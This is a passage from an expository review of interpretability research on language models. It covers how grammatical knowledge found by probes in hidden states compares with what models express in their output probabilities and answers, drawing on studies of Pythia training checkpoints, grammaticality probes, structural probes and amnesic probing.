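Combining hidden states from early in training with a later readout shows that the readout lags behind the hidden states on ordinary text. He and colleagues had the one-billion-parameter Pythia predict the next token in Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Combining the hidden states from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000 lowered the average prediction error by 1.50 nats, which makes the correct token about four and a half times as probable (on a geometric average). For hidden states from step 512, the error fell by 0.15 nats, which makes the correct token 1.16 times as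 probable.

But only 2.3% of these tokens were English. For the English tokens, the best swap gained 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, which made the correct token only about 5% to 7% more probable. The agreement prompts are in English, where the readout seems to have been close to the best available for most words.

One swap did improve agreement accuracy on the simple prompts, from 0.800 to 0.925. It replaced the one-billion-parameter model's readout at step 1,000 with the final readout. But when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566. Rotation does not change how the words' rows are arranged relative to one another, so the gain must have depended on how the final rows happened to line up with the early hidden states, not on a better arrangement of the vocabulary.

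It is hard to say which version is the fairer test. The directions that carry information in the hidden states may shift during training, which would make a late readout a poor match for an early hidden state. But the rotation may undo the change that matters. In the two-number example, rotating (1, 0.1) to point the same way as (0.1, 0.5) would bring back the original error.

The best evidence about causes comes from four small models (31 million parameters each) that He and colleagues trained. All four started with the same random parameters and trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three of them differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal. The lower this rate, the larger the early gap between what a probe could recover and what the output showed. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast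 models, and by step 2,048 in the slow one.

Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave matching results. In the slow model, the hidden states from step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, which lowered the prediction error by 0.91 nats. This gain remained after the rotation. In the fast model, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own readout. The fourth model reached the full learning rate in half the usual number of steps, but this didn't affect the timing of its readout's development.

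These runs show that a slow readout can delay expression, but they did not test agreement. The probes predicted how common the next token would be, in four classes from frequent to rare. He and colleagues trained only one model per condition. The readout makes up about 42% of their small models, compared with about 10% of the one-billion-parameter Pythia. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the two develop together.

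The readout's speed had a large effect on the small models early in training and almost none by the end. After 128 steps, the fast model's prediction error was 1.20 nats lower than the normal model's, but the final errors of all the models were within 0.06 nats of one another. Someone who compared only early checkpoints would have concluded that the fast model was much better.

### A delay without a competing rule

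Unlike suppression, the delay in Pythia can occur without a competing process. Suppose the readout difference in the two-number example is (0, 0.5). The margin is then 1.5 for both subjects, because the subject's number has no effect on the score. This is disuse, and the knowledge counts as dormant because more training connects it to the output.

Once the connection exists, the model uses the information. In the one-billion-parameter model at step 1,000, He and colleagues removed eight directions from the hidden states, which shortened those states by at most 1%. Accuracy on the simple prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.50. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing number features from plural subjects makes a trained Pythia model with 70 million parameters produce singular verbs.

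The first readout in the example, (0.1, 0.5), is a less clear case because the subject's number does affect the output slightly. The margin is 1.6 for plural subjects and 1.4 for singular ones. A constant bias toward *are* makes it win in both cases, so checking only which verb wins would miss this effect, much as the raw pronoun probabilities could hide a preference in Spanish and Italian.

Native expression counts only which verb is more likely, so the subject's number could have a small effect on the output even when the score is 0.50, as it is at step 512. A constant preference for one verb would be unsurprising at that stage, because language models start by predicting common words largely regardless of context. Comparing each margin with the model's average margin would show whether some information about the subject's number had already reached the output. In the example, the average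 is 1.5, and the margins for the two subjects fall on the correct sides of it.

The one-billion-parameter model's results on relative clauses don't fit this account. It scored 0.22 at step 512, well below what a constant preference would give, so something in the sentences pushed it towards the wrong verb. It may have learned a misleading cue, which would be a form of competition. But an immature readout can also favor the wrong verb by accident. In the two-number example, a readout difference of (−1, 0.1) gets both subjects wrong without any competing rule.

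### Gaps at the end of training

By the end of training, the largest of the three Pythia models had no gap on the simple prompts and almost none on the varied phrases, but a gap remained on two sets with relative clauses.

| Prompts | Example | Probe, untrained model | Probe, final | Own readout, final | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | *The keys to the cabinet* | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
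| Varied phrases | *The judge by the street* | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Subject relative clause | *The author that admires the senators* | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Object relative clause | *The author that the senators admire* | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

A late readout probably doesn't explain gaps that last through 143,000 steps. No intermediate readout closed the gaps, and the best ones reached 0.79 and 0.93.

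Part of the probe's success on these two sets does not come from training, since it already scored 0.73 on the untrained model. But this can't account for the whole gap. With the one-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.56 on subject relative clauses before the model was trained, and the final gap was still 0.21.

The probe may also have succeeded on some prompts without identifying the subject. In *The author that admires the senators*, the verb *admires* is itself singular, so a probe could read the number from it. In *The author that the senators admire*, the verb inside the clause agrees with *senators*, so it doesn't indicate the subject's number. The probe scored 1.00 on these prompts too, so they are better evidence that the model encodes the subject's number across a relative clause.

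The output measure is also narrow, since it compares only two words at a time. After subject relative clauses, the correct verb was never the model's most probable next word. The model may give most of the probability to words that fit either a singular or a plural subject, such as an adverb or a comma, rather than to *was* or *were*. A gap of 0.25 therefore describes a choice between two verbs that the model might rarely produce there. It doesn't measure how often the model would make a mistake in its own text.

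He and colleagues don't explain why the gaps persist. The verbs alone can't be responsible, because both sets use the same five pairs, such as *likes* and *like*. Complete disuse is also unlikely, because the model chooses the correct verb well above half the time. Suppression is a plausible explanation for the subject relative clauses, where the plural *senators* comes right before the missing verb and could outweigh the singular *author*. If so, the errors should occur mainly when the two nouns differ in number, and removing the subject's number from the hidden states should cause more errors.

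## Grammaticality measured by probes, by probability and by asking the model

*The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical, because the verb should agree with *key*, but it is short, describes an ordinary situation and contains a common kind of error. *The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted that it wouldn't fit the keyhole* is grammatical, but long and unusual. The ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely to occur, so a model that predicts text well should give it the higher probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to show that grammaticality and likelihood are different.

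Probes can often separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than a model's probabilities do. Pythia showed a similar gap during training, when it encoded the subject's number but still chose the wrong verb. Fully trained models, however, rarely make such errors when they write. Much of the gap between probes and probabilities arises because the two measures include different things.

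### What goes into a sentence's probability

Length can affect a string's probability far more than an agreement error does. If words have a probability of 1 in 20 on average, ten extra words make a sentence about ten trillion times less probable. By comparison, GPT-2 gives *The keys to the cabinets are rusty* only about 3.25 times the probability of *The key to the cabinets are rusty*, according to slides by Futrell (2026).

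Rare words and unusual meanings also lower a sentence's probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares *Cordelia went to the store herself* with *He went to the store herself*. Only the first is grammatical, but *he* is so much more common than *Cordelia* that a model could reasonably assign the second a higher probability.

In their account, a writer starts with a message and either expresses it grammatically or makes an error. If errors are rare, the probability of a grammatical sentence s is roughly the probability of its message m:

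log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one error away requires the same message and also the error:

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

Here ε is the small probability of an error. The constant c depends on how many different errors are possible and on what else the writer might have meant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − c

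This is why minimal pairs work, as long as the two sentences convey the same message. When they don't, an ungrammatical sentence can get a higher probability because its message is more likely. GPT-2 gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference between the two log probabilities also correlated with the difference in how acceptable people found the sentences.

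When the researchers pooled all the English sentences, probability did poorly at separating the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama 3 70B scored above 0.75, although both chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs.

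Corrections for length and word frequency helped only a little. One of the best compares each word's probability in context with its overall frequency, and averages over the N words of the sentence:

score = (1/N) Σ [log p(word | preceding words) − log p(word)]

This removes some of the effect of rare words, but not the effect of an unusual message.

Even a model whose probabilities reflected grammar perfectly could be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that are not in matched pairs. Suppose, with invented figures, that an error always lowers a sentence's log probability by 4, and that everything else makes log probabilities vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. In pairs that differ only in the error, the grammatical sentence always gets the higher probability. But when the sentences are not paired, the AUC is only 0.68 and the correlation between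 log probability and grammaticality is about 0.32.

### Two objections to using probability

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) recounts his examples, in which a model prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

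Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to minimal pairs in particular. They argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold can exist. The probabilities of all possible sentences sum to one, so only finitely many sentences can have a probability above any given positive value. A language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because sentences have no maximum length. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones. They also argue that a fair test has to suit its subject, and that solving a Rubik's cube, for example, is not a fair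 test of a squirrel's intelligence.

This is a good defence of minimal pairs but only a partial answer to Katzir. It explains how a researcher can extract grammar from probabilities, but doesn't show that the model itself distinguishes an ungrammatical sentence from one that is merely unlikely. The hidden states might contain that distinction even if no single output probability does.

### A probe trained on damaged sentences

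Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell original sentences from damaged copies, using the hidden state at the sentence's last token, which is usually a full stop. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, and made the copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. One shuffled sentence begins *It was of you to make jolly up your mind*.

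They did this for six base models (models without instruction tuning) from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with one to nine billion parameters. They chose the layer using only the damaged sentences, then tested the probe on three English benchmarks. BLiMP and SyntaxGym test particular grammatical rules, and CoLA contains labelled sentences from linguistics publications. For comparison, they scored each sentence by its average log probability per token. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models, estimated from the paper's confidence intervals.

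| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs (accuracy) | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, mixed (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, mixed (AUC) | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, mixed (AUC) | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The training sentences look nothing like BLiMP's errors, such as *The cats licked itself*, so the probe can't simply have learned those errors from its labels. The transfer also works in reverse, since a probe trained on BLiMP separated the damaged sentences from the originals with an AUC of at least 0.97.

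Wang and colleagues also tested the probe on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as *The actor won the award* and *The actor won the battle*. The probe did worse than probability on these pairs, which suggests that it doesn't detect just any kind of strangeness.

However, the probe often misjudges grammaticality. On mixed BLiMP sentences, it ranks a randomly chosen ungrammatical sentence above a randomly chosen grammatical one more than a fifth of the time.

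The probability baseline may also be too weak. Dividing a sentence's log probability by its number of tokens can reverse a comparison. A log probability of −30 over 10 tokens averages −3.0, while −32 over 11 tokens averages about −2.9, so the less probable sentence gets the higher score. Wang and colleagues say that averages worked better than totals, but their models' scores on BLiMP pairs are all below the 81.5% that Millière reports for the older GPT-2.

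The probe's scores correlated only weakly with log probability, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probe measures something distinct from probability. That seems right, but the probabilities could still contain the grammatical information. In the invented example above, grammar affects every sentence's probability, yet the correlation is only 0.32.

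### The same probe in other languages

Wang and colleagues also tested the English-trained probes on six other languages, using the four Llama and Gemma models.

| Language and test | Probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish, mixed | 0.62–0.66 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Italian, mixed | 0.55–0.61 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Russian, mixed | 0.44–0.47 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Japanese, mixed | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.70 |
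| Chinese, mixed | 0.55–0.58 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Chinese, in pairs | 0.59–0.65 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Dutch, mixed | 0.58–0.63 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Dutch, in pairs | 0.75–0.86 | 0.69–0.84 |

The probes transferred surprisingly well, given that they were trained only on damaged English. In Russian, probability did worse than guessing because the ungrammatical sentences in that collection tended to be more probable than the grammatical ones. The sentences don't come in pairs, so differences in length, vocabulary and meaning can also affect their probability, and the result is unlikely to mean that the models mistake ungrammatical Russian for grammatical Russian.

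The Dutch results show how much the form of the test matters. In all four models, the probe did better than probability when the researchers mixed the sentences, but worse when they compared the same sentences in pairs, even though the models' knowledge of Dutch was the same in both tests. The Chinese results differ, because the probe did better on pairs too.

### Larger models and particular rules

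Li and Kim used a simpler probe on 25 models, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical sentences (μ₁) and of ungrammatical sentences (μ₀), and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · x is above zero, where x is the sentence's hidden state after subtracting the overall average. θ is the only fitted parameter, so the probe has little capacity to learn the task by itself. Li and Kim fitted it to 1,600 sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The real probe clearly beat the control on 13% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest Pythia model and on 94% in Qwen3 14B.

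On BLiMP pairs, the probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of probability to 6.9 points above it. The probe compared better in larger models (the difference correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.79), but probability did better overall. Wang and colleagues got different results with a more flexible probe and the best layer, usually one in the middle, whereas Li and Kim used only the final layer. How a probe compares with probability therefore depends partly on the probe.

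Li and Kim did more to check what their probe was measuring. In one test, they trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model and rose in some. In another test, they evaluated the probe on implausible sentences, and accuracy fell by about one point on average.

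They also fitted separate probes to the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical and to the word just before it. The probes detected nothing beyond noise at the earlier word, when both sentences could still continue grammatically, but they detected the difference at the next word. Probes fitted to one kind of error often detected others. Together, these results are good evidence that many models, especially larger ones, encode grammaticality partly separately from probability.

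Li and Kim add that this information does not necessarily reach the output probabilities. They point out that the probe did better than probability on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, and worse on others. Wang and colleagues' results show a similar split. The table gives accuracy on pairs, again as the range across their six models.

| Rule | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexives (*The cats licked themselves*) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.90–0.98 |
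| Ellipsis (*Ann has two cats and Bob has three*) | 0.82–0.89 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.79–0.88 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Argument structure (whether a verb can take an object, for example) | 0.65–0.73 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Words like *ever* | 0.67–0.72 | 0.80–0.91 |

The probe leads most on words like *ever*, which usually need a negative word or something similar earlier in the sentence. *Nobody has ever left* is grammatical, but *Everybody has ever left* is not. But swapping *nobody* for *everybody* also changes the meaning, so the message no longer cancels out. Several of BLiMP's tests of this rule use such a swap.

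In a control condition in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026), GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical sentences in this category about 45 times the probability of the grammatical ones (on a geometric average). GPT-2 may not have learned the rule well, but much of the gap could also come from the different words in the two sentences.

Agreement pairs are better matched, but not perfectly. Some change the subject instead of the verb, as in *The patients care for Adam* and *The patient care for Adam*. The model's probabilities for *patient* and *patients* then affect the result before the verb appears. So the probe's better performance on a rule doesn't by itself show that the model encodes something its probabilities don't reflect.

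### Looking for features that detect errors

A model could represent errors more specifically than with a single direction for grammaticality. Hardy and Padó looked for features that become active when a sentence breaks a rule and that lower the sentence's probability. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, they found the features that responded more to BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than to its grammatical ones, and switched those features off.

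If these features detect errors, switching them off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical sentences unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The first prediction held for 6 to 13 of BLiMP's 13 categories, depending on the model. The other two usually failed. In GPT-2, switching off 15 features raised the log probability of sentences with agreement errors by 0.26, but also raised the log probability of correct sentences by 0.23. All three predictions held with statistical reliability for only one category, in GPT-2.

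The third test is stricter than it sounds, because the paper's formula requires the ungrammatical sentences to become more probable than the grammatical ones. For agreement between determiners and nouns (*this cat*, *these cats*), switching off the features raised the ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and the grammatical ones by only 0.05. The features still failed the test because the grammatical sentences remained more probable. Any feature that weakened the model's preference for grammatical sentences without reversing it would also fail.

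Hardy and Padó also acknowledge that their method could miss features that the autoencoder doesn't isolate or that the model spreads over several layers. Their result is evidence against simple, dedicated error detectors. It doesn't conflict with Li and Kim's findings, since a direction in the hidden state can combine many features. Unlike the probes, the interventions show that changing features associated with errors changes the output, though these features also seem to affect fluency in general.

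### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

A researcher can also ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that this underestimates what models know. Hu and colleagues later wrote that a model could know the structure of the language and still be unable to answer if it had never seen the word *grammatical* in training.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He et al.) compared all three measures on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. On grammar, probes scored highest, string probability second, and asking the model which of two sentences was better English last. For syntax, the probes scored 97% and asking scored 56.1%, barely above chance. But the probes had an advantage over the other two measures because they were trained on labelled pairs from the same benchmarks.

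Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probe on damaged sentences. They also gave the models a few labelled examples and asked them to answer yes or no for each new sentence. The probe was more accurate than the models' answers for every model on every benchmark, and the two smallest models answered almost at random on BLiMP. But all six were base models, so some may have struggled with questions of any kind.

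Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, looked at where the information is when a model answers such a question. They trained separate probes on the hidden states of the sentence under judgment and on those of the answer. On BLiMP, the model's answers correlated more strongly with the probe results from the answer (0.56) than with those from the sentence (0.37).

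The study also covered four other kinds of yes/no question, such as whether a text makes sense. Across all five tasks, the researchers put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with examples. Accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points either way for probes at the text, and by up to 2.2 for probes at the answer. The models gave the same answer in all three conditions for only 48% of the items. How the question is posed seems to affect a model's answer much more than what it encodes about the text.

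In a further test, Waldis and colleagues blocked attention from the instruction to everything after it. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points, while probe accuracy at the text fell by only 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that part of the 58-point drop is unsurprising, because a model without access to the instruction may have no indication that it should answer yes or no. When they blocked attention only from the instruction to the text, the models' accuracy fell by just 4 points.

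Instruction tuning also had little effect on the information at the text but substantially increased the information at the answer. He and colleagues, using their own methods, similarly found that the chat models answered questions about grammar better than the base models, while the probe scores hardly changed.

### Encoded too late to affect the sentence

Wang and colleagues' probes read the hidden state at the end of the sentence, as did most of Li and Kim's. In a left-to-right model, that state can only affect what comes next. The model has already computed every probability that goes into the sentence's string probability, so even a model that made full use of the information in that state couldn't change the string probability.

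This differs importantly from Pythia, where the probe read the hidden state from which the model had to predict the verb. A gap between an end-of-sentence probe and string probability doesn't show that information failed to reach the output. Researchers would need to check whether the information affects what the model predicts after the sentence. A model might, for instance, expect more errors in a text that already contains some. Li and Kim similarly mention that models may encode whether statements are true because true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

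The text that models write is better evidence about whether they express their knowledge of grammar. Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models almost always write grammatical sentences but separate them so poorly from ungrammatical ones by probability. Their account can explain most of this. Suppose a common message has a probability of 1 in 100, and the model makes a grammatical error 1% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over ten wrong versions. Each wrong version then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message might have a probability of 1 in a million. The model would give each wrong version ten times the probability of that grammatical sentence, even though 99% of what it writes is correct.

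When a model writes, it chooses at each step among words that could follow the same text. It never has to compare whole sentences with different messages, so its task is much closer to a minimal pair than to a mixed list.

Knowledge of grammar in general is therefore not dormant in these models, because it shows in their own text and in well-matched pairs. The probabilities of mixed sentences are a poor measure of it. A particular rule could still be dormant if a probe detected violations of it while the model kept breaking it in its own text and giving violations higher probability in well-matched pairs. None of these studies establishes that for any rule.

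The case for calling the knowledge dormant is stronger for direct questions. The answer comes after the sentence, so the model could use what it has encoded about the sentence's grammar, but base models often answer badly. Instruction tuning improves the answers without much change in what the probes find at the sentence, but it may also teach a model how to answer questions in general. A more direct test would be to shift a model's hidden states along Li and Kim's direction and see whether its answers about grammaticality change.

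## Parse trees that probes recover but outputs do not track

A probe for grammaticality gives each sentence a single score. The structural probe, introduced by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning in 2019, uses a model's hidden states to reconstruct how the words in a sentence depend on one another. If models rely on this structure to make grammatical choices, models whose hidden states yield more accurate structures should also make better choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models and found almost no relationship between the two.

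The result is a good reason not to use a probe's score in place of testing a model's behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any one model uses the structure it encodes. Testing this requires changing the hidden states and observing the output, and such experiments have had mixed results.

### From distances to a tree

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In *The keys to the cabinet rust*, the subject *keys* depends on the verb *rust*, and the first *the* and *cabinet* depend on *keys*. In the annotation scheme that Agarwal and colleagues used, *to* and the second *the* depend on *cabinet*, so the six-word sentence has five links.

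The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Keys* and *rust* are one link apart, although three words separate them in the sentence. *Cabinet* and *rust* are next to each other but two links apart. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) explains, the tree can be reconstructed from all these distances, since the linked words are exactly the pairs at distance one.

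The structural probe is a matrix B, trained so that for any two words i and j in a sentence

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

where hᵢ and hⱼ are their hidden states. The same matrix has to work for every sentence. Squared distances suit trees because of Pythagoras' theorem. If every link is a step of length one in a new perpendicular direction, the squared straight-line distance between two words equals the number of steps between them.

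To draw the tree for a new sentence, a program links the closest pair of words first, then the next closest, and so on. It skips any link that would close a loop and stops when all the words are connected. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. The table shows these steps for the example, using invented predictions. All the pairs left out of the table have a predicted distance above 1.7.

| Pair | True distance | Predicted distance | In the probe's tree |
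|---|---|---|---|
| *The* – *keys* | 1 | 0.9 | yes |
| *the* – *cabinet* | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| *to* – *cabinet* | 1 | 1.1 | yes |
| *cabinet* – *rust* | 2 | 1.2 | yes, wrongly |
| *keys* – *cabinet* | 1 | 1.4 | yes |
| *keys* – *rust* | 1 | 1.7 | no, it would close a loop |

The probe recovers four of the five true links, so its undirected unlabelled attachment score is 0.8. The score ignores which word in a link is the head and what kind of link it is. The probe missed the only link that matters for choosing between *rust* and *rusts*.

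Such misses are likely in practice. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, computed the score separately for about 40 kinds of link in BERT, GPT-2 and three other models. Probes did best on fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, and worst on links between clauses, such as *burned* and *forgot* in *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*. They recovered links to objects better than links to subjects. Accuracy also fell steeply as the distance between linked words grew over the first few words. Agreement across an attractor depends on a subject link that spans several words, so a probe can have a high average score over all links and still often miss this one.

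### Thirty-two models, three probes and a control

Agarwal and colleagues tested models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one were left-to-right models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and the rest were relatives of BERT or versions of Google's T5. They trained probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences that a parser had annotated, chose the best layer for each model, and ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They checked whether the probes' attachment scores predicted the models' accuracy on the BLiMP pairs.

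They used three syntactic probes: the structural probe, a variant that only rotates and stretches the hidden states, and a probe that identifies each word's head and so must also predict the direction of each link correctly.

A positive result could have been misleading, because a model with generally better hidden states might do well on both measures even if its trees played no part in its choices. The researchers therefore added a non-syntactic control probe. It estimated how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older collection of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

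For each probe, they fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

The table gives the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the line explains. The adjustment for chance can push it slightly below zero.

| Probe | All of BLiMP | Anaphor agreement (*herself* or *himself*) | Subject-verb agreement | Irregular forms (*broke* or *broken*) |
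|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Rotate and stretch | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Head of each word | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layers | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

None of the syntactic probes reliably predicted overall accuracy. Models that scored ten points higher on attachment with the structural probe tended to have BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher. On subject-verb agreement, where trees should matter most, models from which probes recovered better trees did slightly worse, though not reliably.

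Anaphor agreement was the only one of BLiMP's 13 categories with a statistically reliable relationship, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe did similarly well on irregular forms, which shows that a probe can predict one category without measuring any syntax. They add that the result could be due to chance, given so many comparisons.

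That caution seems right, but the control's success may not be so surprising. The control measures how well hidden states preserve information about individual words, and that *broken* is the participle of *break* is a fact about one word. The control also doesn't explain the anaphor result, since adding it to the calculation barely changed the structural probe's slope (from 0.165 to 0.168).

A better reason for doubt is that dependency trees contain little of the information needed to judge these pairs. Choosing *herself* in *Katherine can't help herself* requires knowing the name's usual gender, which no dependency tree includes. The two successful probes are also nearly identical, and the 32 models come from about a dozen families with shared designs and training data. The two significant results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

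### Recovering the link but choosing the wrong sentence

A whole-tree score includes many irrelevant links, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the critical edge, the one link that should determine which sentence in each pair is grammatical. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, it connects *prints* and *aggravate*. In *Ann knew what the waiters found*, which is paired with the ungrammatical *Ann knew that the waiters found*, it connects *what* and *found*.

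The study used four difficult sets of sentence pairs, two for each kind of rule. For most models, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together on only 40% to 60% of the pairs in three of the four sets. The probe often recovered the critical edge when the model preferred the ungrammatical sentence, or missed it when the model preferred the grammatical one.

This match rate, close to a coin toss, is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. Suppose the probe recovers the edge in 90% of sentences and the model gets 50% of pairs right. The match rate then has to lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the two are connected. If each succeeded 90% of the time independently, the match rate would be 82%. The study doesn't compare its match rates with chance, so they can't show how weak the connection is.

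Timing is also a problem for the agreement pairs. To link *prints* to *aggravate*, the probe needs the hidden state at *aggravate*. In a left-to-right model, that state comes too late to influence the choice of verb, just as the end-of-sentence states in the grammaticality studies came too late to affect string probability. The state is also computed from the correct verb form, whose number is a clue to the subject.

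In the pairs with *what*, the link is available in time because the missing object becomes apparent only after *found*. At least one of these two sets was among the three with poor matches, so timing can't explain all three.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared each model's trees for the pairs it got right with its trees for the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had five or more models with reliably better trees for the pairs they got right. This comparison comes closer to testing whether a model's choices depend on its trees. But the sentences in each set come from the same template, so their trees are much alike, and most of the links are irrelevant to the rule being tested.

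### What a weak correlation leaves open

Attachment score and BLiMP accuracy could be uncorrelated across the 32 models even if removing the trees would ruin every model's agreement. If every model encoded the subject's link to the verb well enough, the differences in attachment score would come from other links, and the differences in BLiMP accuracy from other knowledge, such as which nouns are plural.

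A model might also encode a different kind of tree from the one the probe looks for. In *The plays have alarmed Ann*, the verb that agrees with *plays* is *have*, but the annotation scheme links *plays* to *alarmed*. Agarwal and colleagues left such sentences out of the critical-edge test, which reduced the two agreement sets from 1,000 pairs each to 236 and 345. In most of the original sentences, then, even a perfect tree has no direct link between the two words that must agree, so a model could represent agreement very well without its probe score reflecting it.

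A strong correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either, since larger or better-trained models could improve on both measures for unrelated reasons. The study does establish that researchers can't use attachment scores to predict which model will do better on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues did no interventions. Sentences in which the probe recovers the critical edge but the model chooses wrongly are candidates for dormant knowledge, but the model could equally encode the edge and never use it.

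### Removing a property and watching the output

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that linear probes find by repeatedly removing the directions those probes identify. They removed six properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how many words BERT still predicted correctly. Lasri and colleagues later applied the same method to another property, grammatical number.

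Any damage to a hidden state can hurt predictions, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows their results for masked words. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 57% to 58% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link (subject, object and so on) | 71% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
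| Detailed parts of speech | 78% | 675 | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Broad parts of speech | 84% | 240 | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 91% | 95 | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Where phrases begin | 86% | 35 | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Where phrases end | 83% | 52 | 56.2% | 57.3% |

BERT most clearly uses broad parts of speech, since removing them lowered accuracy by about 24 points, while random removal lowered it by only two or three. A probe could also recover phrase boundaries well above chance, but removing them barely changed accuracy. When BERT could see the words instead of having to fill in blanks, removing phrase boundaries slightly improved its accuracy.

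The result for dependency links is uninformative. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions, some of them necessarily redundant, erased everything, as did the random removal. Without that comparison, the large drop in accuracy could easily have been mistaken for proof that BERT depends on syntax. The experiment also targeted only the type of each word's link, not the whole parse tree.

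When the input words were not masked, Elazar and colleagues found practically no relationship between how accurately a probe read a property and how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions (a rank correlation of 0.09). Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but phrase boundaries alone show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read well. However, Elazar and colleagues removed the phrase boundaries at the end of the network, and they suggest that BERT may have already used them in earlier layers. Structural probes usually work best well before the last layer, so a test of whether a model uses its parse trees would also have to intervene earlier.

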